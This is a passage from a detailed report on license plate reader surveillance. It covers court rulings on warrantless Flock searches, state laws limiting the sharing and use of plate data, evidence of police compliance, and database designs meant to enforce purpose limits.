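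An officer's purpose usually doesn't matter either. In Whren v. United States (1996), the Supreme Court held that police may stop a driver who has broken a traffic rule even if they really want to look for drugs. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), it held that once information is no longer private, the Fourth Amendment doesn't stop the government from using it. Purpose has mattered mainly when the government claims it needs no warrant because it isn't doing police work. In 2001, for example, the Court ruled against a public hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and passed the results to the police.

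Two other doctrines left plate reads with almost no protection. In United States v. Knotts (1983), where police used a hidden radio beeper to help them follow a car, the Court said that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. Under the third-party doctrine, which comes from cases about bank records and dialed phone numbers, people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. So the police could photograph any passing plate, and the amendment did not seem to stop them from searching the photographs later.

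### From Carpenter to Chatrie

The Court began to change course in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Phone companies record which cell tower a phone connects to, partly to find weak spots in their networks. Police investigating robberies made a secondary use of these records when they obtained those of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that obtaining seven days of the records was a search. The company had logged Carpenter's position about 101 times a day, and the majority thought that nobody really chooses to share such a log. The Court did not decide whether police need a warrant for less than seven days of records.

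The U.S. Supreme Court answered this question for phones in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. In 2019 a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which made Google find every phone within 150 meters of the credit union during one hour. Google had this data from Location History, a feature that logs a phone's position about every two minutes. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements inside and outside that area. The police then asked for three names. One was Okello Chatrie, who was convicted of the robbery.

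Six justices held that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of them, including Chief Justice Roberts. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the location data as Chatrie's property. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

Kagan found that every factor that mattered in Carpenter applied at least as strongly to Location History. It is more precise than the cell-site records in Carpenter, placing a phone within about 20 meters some 720 times a day and sometimes showing which floor of a building the phone is on. It lets the police look back at anyone's movements, or at everyone who visited a place, without choosing a target in advance. People use it as a personal journal, so they reasonably regard it as their own.

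The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan answered that even a short period can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment's protection doesn't depend on the police taking a lot of data. The government also said that users had chosen to turn the feature on. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompts them to do so without explaining how closely it will track them.

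The U.S. Supreme Court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid and left that question to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia. The majority also set no rule for what the police may later do with the other users' data. The data Google handed over included trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

For plate readers, the most important passage is about Knotts. Kagan gave two reasons why that case didn't help the government. The beeper was crude, and it followed a car only on public roads, whereas a phone goes indoors with its owner. A network of AI cameras is much more sophisticated than a beeper, but it sees only roads and parking lots.

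### The car with California plates

In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, was parked beside a highway when a Mazda SUV with California plates drove past. It was a rental, according to Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026), and rental cars often have plates from another state. Alaniz followed the SUV only because of its plate, then looked up the plate in Flock's national database. Reason points out that he had seen no violation and had no evidence to investigate, but he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, so an auditor reading the log would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

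The search returned more than 50 sightings of the car in several states over a month, including sightings on a short trip from Locust Grove, Oklahoma, to the California-Arizona border and back toward Missouri. Alaniz then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle. Constantin (2026) reports in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* that the stop was for following another car too closely, while Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that she had changed lanes without signaling.

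Alaniz gave Kyle a warning, questioned her about her travels and told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. She refused to let him search the car, so he held her until a police dog arrived. Officers then found a large quantity of methamphetamine, and prosecutors charged her with possessing it with intent to distribute.

On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill of the federal district court in Tulsa ruled that the stop was lawful but that the delay and the Flock search were unconstitutional, and she excluded the evidence that followed. Hill accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but relied on Chatrie because the cameras record everyone and let the police look back in time. She answered the argument about public roads by noting that people carrying phones can also be seen in public.

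Hill objected mainly that the police can catalog people's movements over a long period and then, Smalley reports, "use that information for any purpose whenever convenient". That is close to an argument for a purpose limit, but her remedy was a warrant.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Hill acknowledged that neither the Supreme Court nor her own appeals court had settled the question. Constantin reports that three other federal courts in Oklahoma had ruled the other way. Flock said it expected an appeal and a reversal. As of October 7, the authorities had not said whether they would appeal, and *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), a late-November report, mentions no appeal.

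### Why most judges distinguish plate readers from phones

That report covers a ruling by Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, in the week of November 23. A man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had cited Hill's decision and asked Lewis to exclude evidence from a plate reader database. Lewis refused, relying on the rule that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads. He said each read is a "snapshot" that exists only if a car happens to pass a camera. Hill had warned that the cameras could come to resemble a fleet of drones over a city, but Lewis said he had to rule on the existing facts and could not speculate about what Flock might become.

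The numbers support Lewis. At 101 positions a day, Carpenter's phone company would have logged about 3,000 in a month. Google would have logged more than 21,000 in the same time. The search in Oklahoma found just over 50, though those were enough for a deputy to reconstruct a trip across several states and question the driver about it. The refusal to look ahead is harder to defend, because the Supreme Court said in Carpenter that its rule had to account for more advanced systems already in use or in development.

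Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued over the city's network of 176 Flock cameras, and Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city. He reasoned that the cameras photograph cars at fixed points on public roads and don't follow drivers constantly, so they don't capture the whole of anyone's movements. According to The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*, he found that the network was not extensive enough to be unconstitutional. A court could therefore rule differently if a city keeps adding cameras, though nobody knows how many would be too many.

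Soyfer and Frommer (2026) filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* in the Norfolk case with the Fourth Circuit on April 13, and EPIC filed a supporting brief a week later. Both briefs predate Chatrie, so the judges will have to consider a Supreme Court decision that Davis did not have. The appeal was still pending in October.

The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit claiming that San Jose's warrantless searches of data from its nearly 500 license plate cameras violated the state constitution. EFF, which represents the two nonprofit groups that sued, says it will appeal. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, say the judge ignored Supreme Court decisions on how revealing location data becomes when it accumulates. Reason describes the result as typical, because state and federal judges have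 generally seen important differences between tracking a phone and photographing passing cars.

Some judges who allowed these searches had doubts. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, Judge Philip Calabrese called the question "close and difficult". An opinion from the same court, excerpted in *N.D.Ohio*, compares how much data earlier cases involved, often only two or three images or locations. The largest history of one car's movements on its list was 106 reads over four and a half months, or about 24 a month, less than half the rate in Oklahoma. The judge admitted the evidence but warned that the technology had taken a "qualitative leap forward" and that police who searched without a warrant were putting their evidence at risk.

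In its own defense, Flock Safety argues in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* that *Carpenter* did not call conventional camera tools into question. That is correct, but the justices were thinking of security cameras, and a searchable national network probably does not count as conventional.

In *Freeman v. Redfearn* (2026), a similar lawsuit in Boulder, Colorado, William Freeman and Gwen Steel argue that the city can track nearly all their movements, in violation of the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. Freeman passes five Flock cameras on his way to work, and Steel passes others on her way to gatherings at an Islamic center. On November 18, Boulder County District Court Judge Michael Kotlarczyk found their claim plausible and refused to dismiss it. He left open whether Flock's network violates the state constitution, calling that "a question for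 another day" (Roberts, *Judge*, 2026), though the plaintiffs' attorney described the decision as the first ruling that it does.

The Boulder case also shows that a purpose limit can be used against the person in the record. Freeman asked the police for the reads of his own car. A records supervisor replied that officers could use the system only for documented criminal investigations, and that searching it for him would break department policy and the contract. The judge rejected that argument because a city can't use a contract to avoid the state's public records law.

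### What excluding evidence can and can't do

Excluding evidence helps defendants most when, as in Kyle's case, the prosecution depends on what the officers found. But even when a defendant wins the constitutional argument, courts often admit the evidence if the police acted in good faith. Alito predicted that this would happen to Chatrie. The police had relied on a warrant, and the evidence at stake could include a gun, nearly $100,000 in cash and a confession. Officers who searched plate databases when nearly every court allowed it could also argue that they acted in good faith.

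Someone whom immigration agents find through a plate search has even less protection. In INS v. Lopez-Mendoza (1984), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government can generally use illegally obtained evidence in deportation hearings, which are civil proceedings. The justices left open a possible exception for the worst violations. They also held that a court can't exclude a person's body or identity, so an illegal search that leads agents to someone doesn't prevent the government from deporting them.

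People who are never charged have no trial at which to exclude evidence. The woman whom Texas deputies looked for after her abortion was never charged, and drivers usually don't learn that an officer has searched for their cars. Chrisanna Elser found out because a police sergeant in Columbine Valley, Colorado, falsely accused her of stealing a $25 package and cited Flock records of her car as proof. She is suing the police and Flock over the warrantless tracking (Prentzel and Lenz, 2026, *Denver woman sues police, Flock Safety after being falsely accused*). Suing federal agents would be harder, because the Supreme Court refused in Egbert v. Boule (2022) to allow a damages claim against a Border Patrol agent accused of using excessive force.

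A warrant requirement would do more than excluding evidence alone, because it would stop some searches before they happened. A judge would be unlikely to approve a search to check a job applicant, for instance, since there would be no crime to investigate. Officers could still search without a warrant in an emergency, such as a kidnapping.

The effect on immigration searches would be smaller. Hill objected to tracking people over an extended period, but agents who want to arrest someone may need only the latest sighting of the car. They could also wait for a hotlist alert, which involves no search of past reads. Returning to the country after deportation is a federal crime, so a judge could still approve some immigration searches. A warrant controls how officers get a record, but once they have it lawfully, little in current Fourth Amendment law stops them from passing it to another agency.

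### Should the Constitution limit use as well?

Some scholars think the Constitution should limit later searches of stored records. Harold Krent argued in *Of Diaries and Data Banks* (1995) that the government's later use of something it has lawfully seized can itself be unreasonable. Orin Kerr made a narrower proposal in *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (2015). When officers copy a whole computer to find the few files a warrant describes, Kerr would let them look through everything but use only the files the warrant covers.

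American courts have come close to limiting later searches of stored records. In 2003, Army investigators with a warrant copied the hard drives of Stavros Ganias, an accountant, while investigating two of his clients. The government kept the copies, which included his own files, and in 2006 obtained a second warrant to search those files for evidence that he had evaded taxes. In 2014, three judges of the federal appeals court in New York ruled that keeping the unrelated files for so long had violated the Fourth Amendment. Two years later, the full court upheld his conviction because the agents had acted in good faith, without deciding whether keeping the files was unconstitutional.

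The same appeals court went further in 2019, in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, whose emails the government had collected without a warrant while monitoring foreigners abroad. It held that searching the stored emails was a separate event that must itself be reasonable. In a decision released in January 2025, a trial judge ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant to search those emails, but admitted the evidence because the FBI had acted in good faith. If courts applied the appeals court's reasoning to license plate readers, an officer would need a separate justification to search the stored records, even though the camera had lawfully photographed the car.

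Opponents say that legislatures should write these rules. Kerr has himself urged courts to be cautious about new technology, in *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004), because legislators can gather more information and revise a rule that works badly. Chatrie shows how slowly courts can act. The robbery took place in 2019, and by the time the Court ruled in 2026, Google had moved Location History onto users' own phones and said it could no longer answer such warrants. Ric Simmons, in *The Mirage of Use Restrictions* (2017), argues that the law should keep focusing on how the government collects information. Supervising use would also be harder, since a judge would have to follow a record through every agency that received it, usually with no one there to complain.

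These are good reasons not to have judges manage databases. But if the matter is left to legislatures, people have no protection when the legislature itself widens the purpose, as Congress did with the census in 1942 and later with DNA. Only a constitutional limit could bind the legislature. Germany's constitutional court enforces such a limit mostly by reviewing the laws that permit reuse, so it doesn't have to track how each record is used.

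Such a limit might still do little for drivers. A test like Germany's depends on whether the police could collect the data again, and under most American judges' view of plate readers, they always could. Gorsuch's approach has a similar gap. He compares Google's users to someone who hands car keys to a valet for a particular purpose and still owns the car. By that reasoning, an agreed purpose could matter in court, but drivers have no agreement with Flock, and the police say they own the reads.

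The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In his dissent, Alito noted that the Court had upheld Maryland's DNA collection in Maryland v. King partly because a state law regulated how officials could use the records. On that reasoning, a legislature that wants its cameras to survive a constitutional challenge has a reason to write use limits into law, which judges can then enforce. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024) reports that a state judge in McClain County, Oklahoma, had already refused to admit plate reader evidence, citing state privacy statutes and a 2016 law meant to reduce uninsured driving.

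## Have state limits on license plate data been obeyed?

Judges have mostly left the regulation of plate readers to legislatures. Government Technology reported in March 2026 that at least 23 states besides Washington had regulated the cameras since 2007. The Albuquerque Journal's *Governor signs into law bill restricting sharing of license plate camera data* cites a lower count of at least 16 besides New Mexico. Investigators have found police departments in California and Illinois breaking these laws, usually by letting police in other states access their camera data. Washington, Oregon, New Mexico and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 to restrict this sharing, but there is little evidence yet on whether police are obeying them.

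### What the laws limit

| State | In force | Permitted uses | Deletion limit | Access for police in other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2016 | Set by each agency's own policy | None for local police | None, according to the attorney general |
| Illinois | 2024 | Ban on sharing for immigration and abortion cases | None in this law | After a written declaration |
| Virginia | July 2025 | Listed in the law | 21 days | With a warrant or subpoena |
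| Washington | March 30, 2026 | Listed in the law | 21 days | Only as a court case requires |
| Oregon | March 31, 2026 | Police work that respects the state's sanctuary laws | 30 days | For a specific request, not continuously |
| New Mexico | July 1, 2026 | Ban on sharing for immigration and abortion cases | None in the bill as introduced | After a written declaration |
| Connecticut | October 1, 2026 | Listed in the law | 21 days | Three nearby states after a written promise, others with a warrant |

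Of these tools, a list of permitted uses comes closest to a purpose limit. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), police may use plate readers to look for stolen vehicles, missing or endangered people, people with outstanding warrants, and vehicles involved in a felony or gross misdemeanor (a serious misdemeanor). Parking and transportation agencies have their own short lists. An officer who willfully searches for any other reason commits a gross misdemeanor. Police in Little Elm, Texas, appear to have checked a job applicant's car, which could be a crime in Washington.

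California's 2015 law, Senate Bill 34 (SB 34), does not list the permitted uses of license plate data. McGuireWoods' *California's Automated License Plate Recognition Law Draws Increased Litigation Exposure* (2026) explains that each operator must instead write and publish a usage policy. A purpose limit in California can therefore be as broad as the police department wants.

Washington and Connecticut also forbid particular uses, including immigration enforcement. Washington's law lists the databases that police may check plates against, and the list omits ICE's "Immigration Violator" file. Connecticut's law allows checks against the whole National Crime Information Center, which includes that file, so only the ban on immigration enforcement stops departments there from checking plates against it. Washington also bars agencies from putting plate readers at schools, places of worship, courts,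 food banks or certain clinics, or in the parking lots next to them.

Some states let police share the data with outside agencies that first promise in writing to obey the limits. The New Mexico Legislature's *An Act Relating to License Plate Readers* (2026), as introduced, requires an out-of-state agency to declare that it won't use the data for immigration enforcement or to investigate health care that is legal in New Mexico. The declaration must include a case number. Police must also tell the attorney general every quarter how many requests came without one.

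Connecticut's rules are more detailed, according to a summary by the state legislature's research office, *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026). Police may share plate data with police in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island if the requesting agency makes a similar promise. They may join a data-sharing network only if it requires every participant to sign a declaration. Agencies elsewhere, including federal ones, need a judge's warrant, except to follow up a possible match in the federal terrorist database.

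Deletion limits for plate reads that police don't need for a case vary widely. New Hampshire has long required police to delete most reads within three minutes, while some California departments keep reads for up to a year.

Audit rules determine what evidence of misuse will exist. Washington agencies must log the purpose, offense type and case number of each search, keep the logs for two years, and audit them annually. Nanguneri (2026) reports in *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* that the vendor must give each Oregon police agency monthly and quarterly audits, which the public can also see. These audits cover what officers searched for, why, and for which other agencies.

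The laws also differ in whom people can sue. In Washington anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages. Oregon lets people sue vendors that sell or share data intentionally or through gross negligence. In Connecticut an individual can ask a court to stop an agency's violations but can't get damages from the agency. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation from a vendor.

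California has allowed private lawsuits for a decade, but its courts now disagree about who can bring one. Manatt's *Reading the Fine Print*, another law firm's note, reports that an appeals court revived the law in a February 2026 case against a parking company, which set off a wave of class actions. On July 20 a different panel ruled against a driver suing a company that supplies plate data, holding that collecting the data is not by itself a harm, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds license plate data collection alone not harm* (2026). *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm* (King, 2026) reports that civil liberties groups have asked the state's highest court to review that decision. If the July ruling stands, few drivers will be able to enforce the law, because someone whose car an officer looked up for the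 wrong reason usually can't show any further loss.

### California's dispute over "public agency"

SB 34 forbids a public agency from sharing plate data "except to another public agency". It defines a public agency as the state, "any city, county, or city and county", or any of their agencies. Some California police departments interpreted "any city" to include cities in other states.

A state auditor's report on four law enforcement agencies, published in February 2020, gave early evidence that departments were careless with the data. The auditor told agencies to bring their policies into line with state law and to consider more carefully whether to share data. The report also found that 99.9 percent of the 320 million images Los Angeles stored showed vehicles that were not on a hotlist when photographed.

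Lawsuits and public pressure then changed some departments' practices. The ACLU sued the Marin County sheriff, who settled in 2022 by agreeing to stop sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. The San Diego news outlet inewsource (2022) reported that police in La Mesa and Escondido did the same, although Escondido's chief said the department could resume if the law changed or became clearer. In May 2023 EFF and the ACLU's California branches wrote to 71 police agencies whose records showed they were still sharing with other states. That October Attorney General Rob Bonta sent a bulletin to all the state's police saying that the law forbids such sharing.

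Police in El Cajon, near San Diego, kept sharing license plate data with police in other states. In August 2025 the chief, Jeremiah Larson, told KPBS, a local public broadcaster, "We do not believe we are in violation of state law". He added that if California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, felt strongly about it, he would have acted by then. Bonta sued the city on October 3. *License Plate Data Sharing Prompts California to Sue City* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the complaint lists police in at least 26 other states as recipients.

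The evidence against El Cajon comes from its police department's published list of the agencies it shares license plate data with. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Petition*, from January 2026, names agencies in Alabama, Minnesota, Ohio and Texas. It adds that Flock's settings would let El Cajon share only with California agencies, as many other departments do. So if Attorney General Rob Bonta reads the state's rule correctly, El Cajon broke it by choice.

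Bonta's reading seems better. If "any city" covered Houston, El Cajon could give plate data to Houston's police but probably not to the Texas state police, since "the state" in a California statute normally means California. The legislature seems unlikely to have wanted that. But a judge has not settled the question. Coffey (2026) reported in *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* that the case was still in court in late October, a year after Bonta filed it and nearly three years after the bulletin.

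Some violations don't depend on that dispute. The Riverside County log showed that California officers have run searches for ICE, and data from San Francisco reached out-of-state agencies through a fusion center. A city's settings could also share more data than its officials intended. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026), an NPR report, lists Santa Cruz among several California cities whose data had gone into Flock's national network without officials' knowledge.

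The legislature tried to tighten SB 34 in 2025. The bill would have required police to delete most license plate reads after 60 days and submit to random audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after police objected, according to WTOP's *California sues, says El Cajon police are illegally sharing license plate info* (2025).

### Illinois, Virginia and Connecticut

Illinois was among the first states to require a written declaration. Its law, in effect since January 2024, bars police from sharing plate data for immigration or abortion cases. In June 2025 the Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, said that outside police had searched camera data from Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, 262 times for immigration-related reasons between January and April.

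Giannoulias's office then audited data from 12 local police agencies. In August it reported that an undisclosed Flock pilot program had given Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras too, and Giannoulias told the company to end it. The audit found a violation by the vendor that a police department could have missed in its own settings. But the 262 searches are a minimum, because the count includes only those for which officers wrote an honest reason.

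The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism reported in 2025 that police had searched data from the state's Flock license plate cameras nearly 3,000 times for immigration purposes over about a year. Virginia's law limiting the use of this data took effect only at the end of that period, in July 2025. The searches are therefore evidence that a limit was needed, but not that police ignored one.

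Connecticut's situation before its 2026 law was similar. Napack, in *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement*, describes a CT Insider investigation that found out-of-state agencies had searched the state's cameras thousands of times for reasons such as "ICE-assist". The state's Trust Act already restricted what local police could tell immigration agents. Representative Steve Stafstrom said that uploading data to a network anyone could search "certainly circumvents that".

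### What happens when the data crosses a state line

Suppose police in a Connecticut town shared their license plate camera data nationally in 2025, and a deputy in Texas searched the network to help ICE. Connecticut's Trust Act bound the town's police but not the deputy, who answered to a Texas sheriff under Texas law. Connecticut had no power over how long the sheriff's office kept any results the deputy saved, or with whom it shared them.

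A state could try to punish out-of-state officers who misuse its data. Washington's criminal penalty covers "any person" who willfully misuses a plate reader system, which might include an officer in Texas. But prosecutors would have to learn about the search, prove that the officer knew about Washington's limit and get the officer into a Washington court. It is much easier to stop local police from sharing data and vendors from opening access to it, and most of the 2026 rules target those two groups.

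Vendors in Washington must turn off sharing with unauthorized agencies by default and install controls that block it. They also may not change a system in ways that affect sharing "without the knowledge or explicit consent" of the agency. The word "or" weakens this rule, because a vendor could argue that it only has to tell the police about a change, not get their agreement.

Connecticut requires agencies' new and renewed plate reader contracts to bar the vendor from selling the data, sharing it without written permission, or giving access to anyone it reasonably believes will use the data for immigration enforcement. The vendor must also accept that people can sue it in Connecticut under Connecticut law. Braga (2026), in *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*, reported in late November that Flock's contracts now differ by state in this way. Older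 contracts don't need these terms until the agency renews them.

As originally passed, the Connecticut act would also have barred vendors from storing one agency's plate data with another's, which would have made a shared database hard to run. The legislature removed that rule before the act took effect, so keeping Connecticut's plate data from people who shouldn't have it depends on access settings and promises.

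A Connecticut police department can't easily check a promise from another state's police, because it will usually have only the outside officer's stated reason as evidence. If it suspects that an outside agency broke its promise, it must tell the state's police standards council. The council investigates and can order every police department in Connecticut to stop sharing with that agency, even after one violation.

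### Early evidence from the 2026 laws

Washington has produced the most evidence so far, but all of it is paperwork. Every agency with plate readers must register with the attorney general, and its head must certify that the system complies with the law and that the agency has a policy and trains its officers. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General listed 58 registered agencies as of August 27, 2026 (50 city police departments and eight sheriff's offices). The office has not independently verified their certifications.

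If every city with cameras had kept them and registered, that list would be longer. *House OKs regulations on license plate cameras* (Diamond, 2026) reported in March that at least 80 Washington cities had installed plate readers. Some have since ended their contracts, and others may have registered after August. The statute gave agencies 180 days, until September 26, although the attorney general's office says there is no fixed deadline. Any city still using unregistered cameras is breaking the law, but we can't tell from the list whether any city is doing so.

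University of Washington researchers had linked 18 departments to Border Patrol access, and 11 of them had registered by late August, including those in Yakima, Richland and Prosser. The seven that had not registered included Renton, Arlington and Lakewood. The Herald's *Automated license plate reader bill heads to governor's desk* (2026) reported in March that the future of Everett's cameras was undecided, but the city's police registered in July.

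Better evidence from Washington will take another year. The attorney general has until July 2027 to publish model policies. Agencies then have until December 2027 to adopt their own and to submit their first annual reports, with the results of their internal audits and the name of every government body that had access to their data.

Other states could produce useful records sooner. New Mexico's first full quarter under its law ended on September 30, and the number of requests that arrived without a declaration would show whether outside police know about the rule. Oregon's monthly audits could provide similar evidence if someone reviews them. Connecticut's act had been in force for only two months by early December.

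Outsiders may again be the first to find violations. Ky Fireside, who served on the group that advised Oregon lawmakers, said, "Every misuse of the system that we found was because of the public". The new laws in Washington, Oregon, New Mexico and Connecticut make such work harder by keeping plate reads out of public records requests, which also protects drivers from stalkers. Washington and Connecticut help by leaving the search logs open, with plate details removed, so people can still check the reasons officers gave.

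### Do the laws block too much or too little?

Police object to the limits because criminals cross state lines. Michigan Public reports that plate readers helped locate the man suspected of the December 2025 shooting at Brown University in Rhode Island, whose body police found at a storage facility in New Hampshire. If New Hampshire police wanted Connecticut's plate data in a similar case now, they would need a warrant, because New Hampshire is not one of the three states that can get the data with a written promise. Republican legislators in Connecticut raised the same concern, and Representative David Rutigliano called the limits "virtue signaling," though he acknowledged a civil liberties case for them.

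A warrant takes time, but judges can often issue one within hours when there is good evidence of a murder. The more serious problem is that a detective has to know which state to ask. No procedure based on individual requests can replace a nationwide search, which can find a car in a state where nobody thought to look.

The laws have restricted police less within their own states. Bernalillo County's sheriff testified in favor of New Mexico's bill, and his office said it would set clear limits on the cameras while letting officers keep using them. Flock Safety's *What Does Washington Senate Bill 6002 Mean for ALPR Use in Washington?* (2026) calls Washington's law one of the strictest in the country, but says police may still use plate readers for most criminal investigations.

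Civil liberties advocates doubt that the Washington and Oregon laws do enough. Representative Brianna Thomas, the only Democrat in the Washington House to vote against the state's license plate reader bill, said it "doesn't meet the scale of the harms", according to the Herald's *Automated license plate reader regulations close to becoming WA law* (2026). The American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Washington Enacts the Driver Privacy Act* reports that the ACLU of Washington called the 21-day limit on keeping data a compromise, only slightly shorter than the 30 days that had been usual. In Oregon, Fireside doubted that ordinary people could find lawyers to take on a large vendor, and objected that the state's law requires end-to-end encryption without defining it.

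The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) would require agencies to delete reads after 48 hours unless a specific exception applied. Police in other states would always need a warrant or other court order to get the data, and no outside body could log in directly. Courts would exclude evidence that an agency had collected or disclosed illegally. A person injured by a violation could recover actual damages or a fixed $1,000, which would avoid much of the dispute in California about proving a loss.

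Washington's law already resembles the model bill in several ways, including its ban on illegally obtained evidence, although that ban covers only knowing violations. The model bill is looser in one respect, in that it would let police use plate readers to catch unregistered or uninsured vehicles and those with overdue inspections, as long as they don't target people by race, ethnicity or income. Washington's list of permitted uses doesn't include these minor offenses. Including them is a surprising choice for a bill meant to limit surveillance, because it gives police a reason to stop many more drivers.

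### Does ending the contract end the collection?

Some cities decided that no limit was good enough and stopped using the cameras. Michigan Public reported that at least 30 localities had switched off their Flock cameras or canceled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026. In July 2026, Cushing wrote in *license plate readers*, a series of posts for the technology site Techdirt, that dozens of cities were trying to get rid of the cameras. Flock says that far more police agencies are joining than leaving.

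Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, took the city's data out of the statewide and national networks, shared it with only two local agencies and cut retention from 30 days to 14. Residents still objected, and the city council ended the contract with Flock. Mayor Becky Daggett said she had hoped more guardrails would be enough but came to see that people no longer trusted the company. In Santa Cruz, council member Susie O'Hara was disturbed that the city's audits had found other California departments running what looked like immigration searches, which keeping data inside the state would not have stopped.

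Hillsborough, North Carolina, stopped using Flock because of the company's "good faith" disclosure clause. Staunton, Virginia, ended its contract after Langley told customers that activists were making a "coordinated attack" on the company and the police. The city's police chief, Jim Williams, replied that the residents asking questions were practicing democracy.

Canceling a contract doesn't immediately stop the cameras. Evanston, Illinois, decided to leave Flock after the state audit in August 2025. Flock removed cameras and then put some back without permission, and the city covered them with plastic. In Eugene, Oregon, local authorities confirmed that a camera had been switched on without the city's consent before they stopped using the system. Such cases may be why two groups suing San Diego are asking a judge both to end the city's contracts and to have the cameras removed (Daylight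 San Diego, *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego*, 2026).

After a city takes its cameras down, drivers there may still pass cameras owned by the county, a neighboring city, a store or a homeowners' association. The council has no say over what those owners record or share. State law determines whether the city's own police can still use data from those cameras. Washington police need a warrant to get privately held plate data, and New Mexico's bill, as introduced, requires a court order. Without such a rule, officers can still ask a store for its plate data after their city cancels its own camera contract.

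## Can software or encryption enforce a purpose?

A deputy who searches another state's cameras for ICE may be breaking that state's law, but the software runs the search anyway. For more than twenty years, computer scientists have tried to build such rules into systems so that they block forbidden uses. Their methods range from a label on each record to encryption that no single person can undo. Large companies use some of these methods daily, while others exist only as research designs.

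### Purpose labels in a database

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed storing with each record the purposes its subject has agreed to. In the paper's example, Alice lets an online bookseller use her data only to complete her purchase, while Bob also wants book recommendations. Every query has to declare a purpose. The database checks whether the person asking may use that purpose and whether the purpose covers the fields requested, then hides every record whose subject hasn't agreed to that purpose. A query for "recommendations" would return Bob's books but not Alice's.

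The design is also meant to catch misuse by an employee who stays within her permissions. Mallory, who works in customer service, can't read credit card numbers, because only the billing program has access to them. But her department needs email addresses to answer questions about orders, so she could steal all of them under the purpose "purchase". The database would compare her query with earlier ones and flag it as unusual, much as Flock's Audit Assistance does with searches.

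Agrawal and colleagues offered this as a rough design, and others later built prototypes under the name purpose-based access control. *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (2021) lists versions for Oracle, IBM, Microsoft and other databases. Many arrange purposes in a hierarchy, so that permission for "criminal investigation" could also cover "burglary", according to *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025). The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes a system that applies purpose-based access control to a whole data warehouse by generating masked views of the data.

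A plate reader system could work the same way. In Washington, it would label each read with the purposes on the state's list, such as finding stolen vehicles and missing people. A search declared as immigration enforcement would return nothing, even if the officer had never heard of the law. But an officer who falsely declared "stolen vehicle" would get the reads, because the system can check only the declared purpose, not what the officer plans to do with the results.

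Tying purposes to jobs makes it harder to lie about a purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) describes systems in which a user can open a record only if the purpose of the user's role matches that of the record. Under such a system, an ICE agent could not open a record by claiming to be looking for a stolen car. This works less well for someone with two jobs, such as a Florida wildlife officer who also has immigration duties. Refusing access can also be dangerous, so some hospitals let physicians open any record in an emergency.

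Purpose labels therefore stop honest mistakes and people whose role gives them no valid purpose to declare. Whoever maintains the list of purposes can get around them by adding a purpose. An administrator with full control of the computer can also bypass the database and read its files. Agrawal and colleagues suggested encrypting the files to prevent this but noted that encrypted data is hard to search.

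### Labels that follow the data

A purpose label on a table has no effect once someone copies the contents into another table. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built a system called Policy Zones to address this and uses it on a very large scale. The company had reason to do so, because in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Facebook had used phone numbers people gave for account security to target advertising.

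Suppose an engineer writes a query that counts how many messages each Messenger user sends per day. The input table is labeled MESSAGING_DATA, which limits its use to certain purposes. According to Meta (2025), software analyzes the query before it runs and blocks it unless the output table has the same label. In general, the system requires derived data to be at least as restricted as its source. Meta says the system controls access to millions of datasets and checks tens of millions of data flows a day.

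The labels also apply to trained models. When Meta trains a spam filter on messaging data, the model gets the same label as the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier pointed out that a purpose limit on data doesn't cover a model trained on it. The labels partly solve this problem, but only inside one company.

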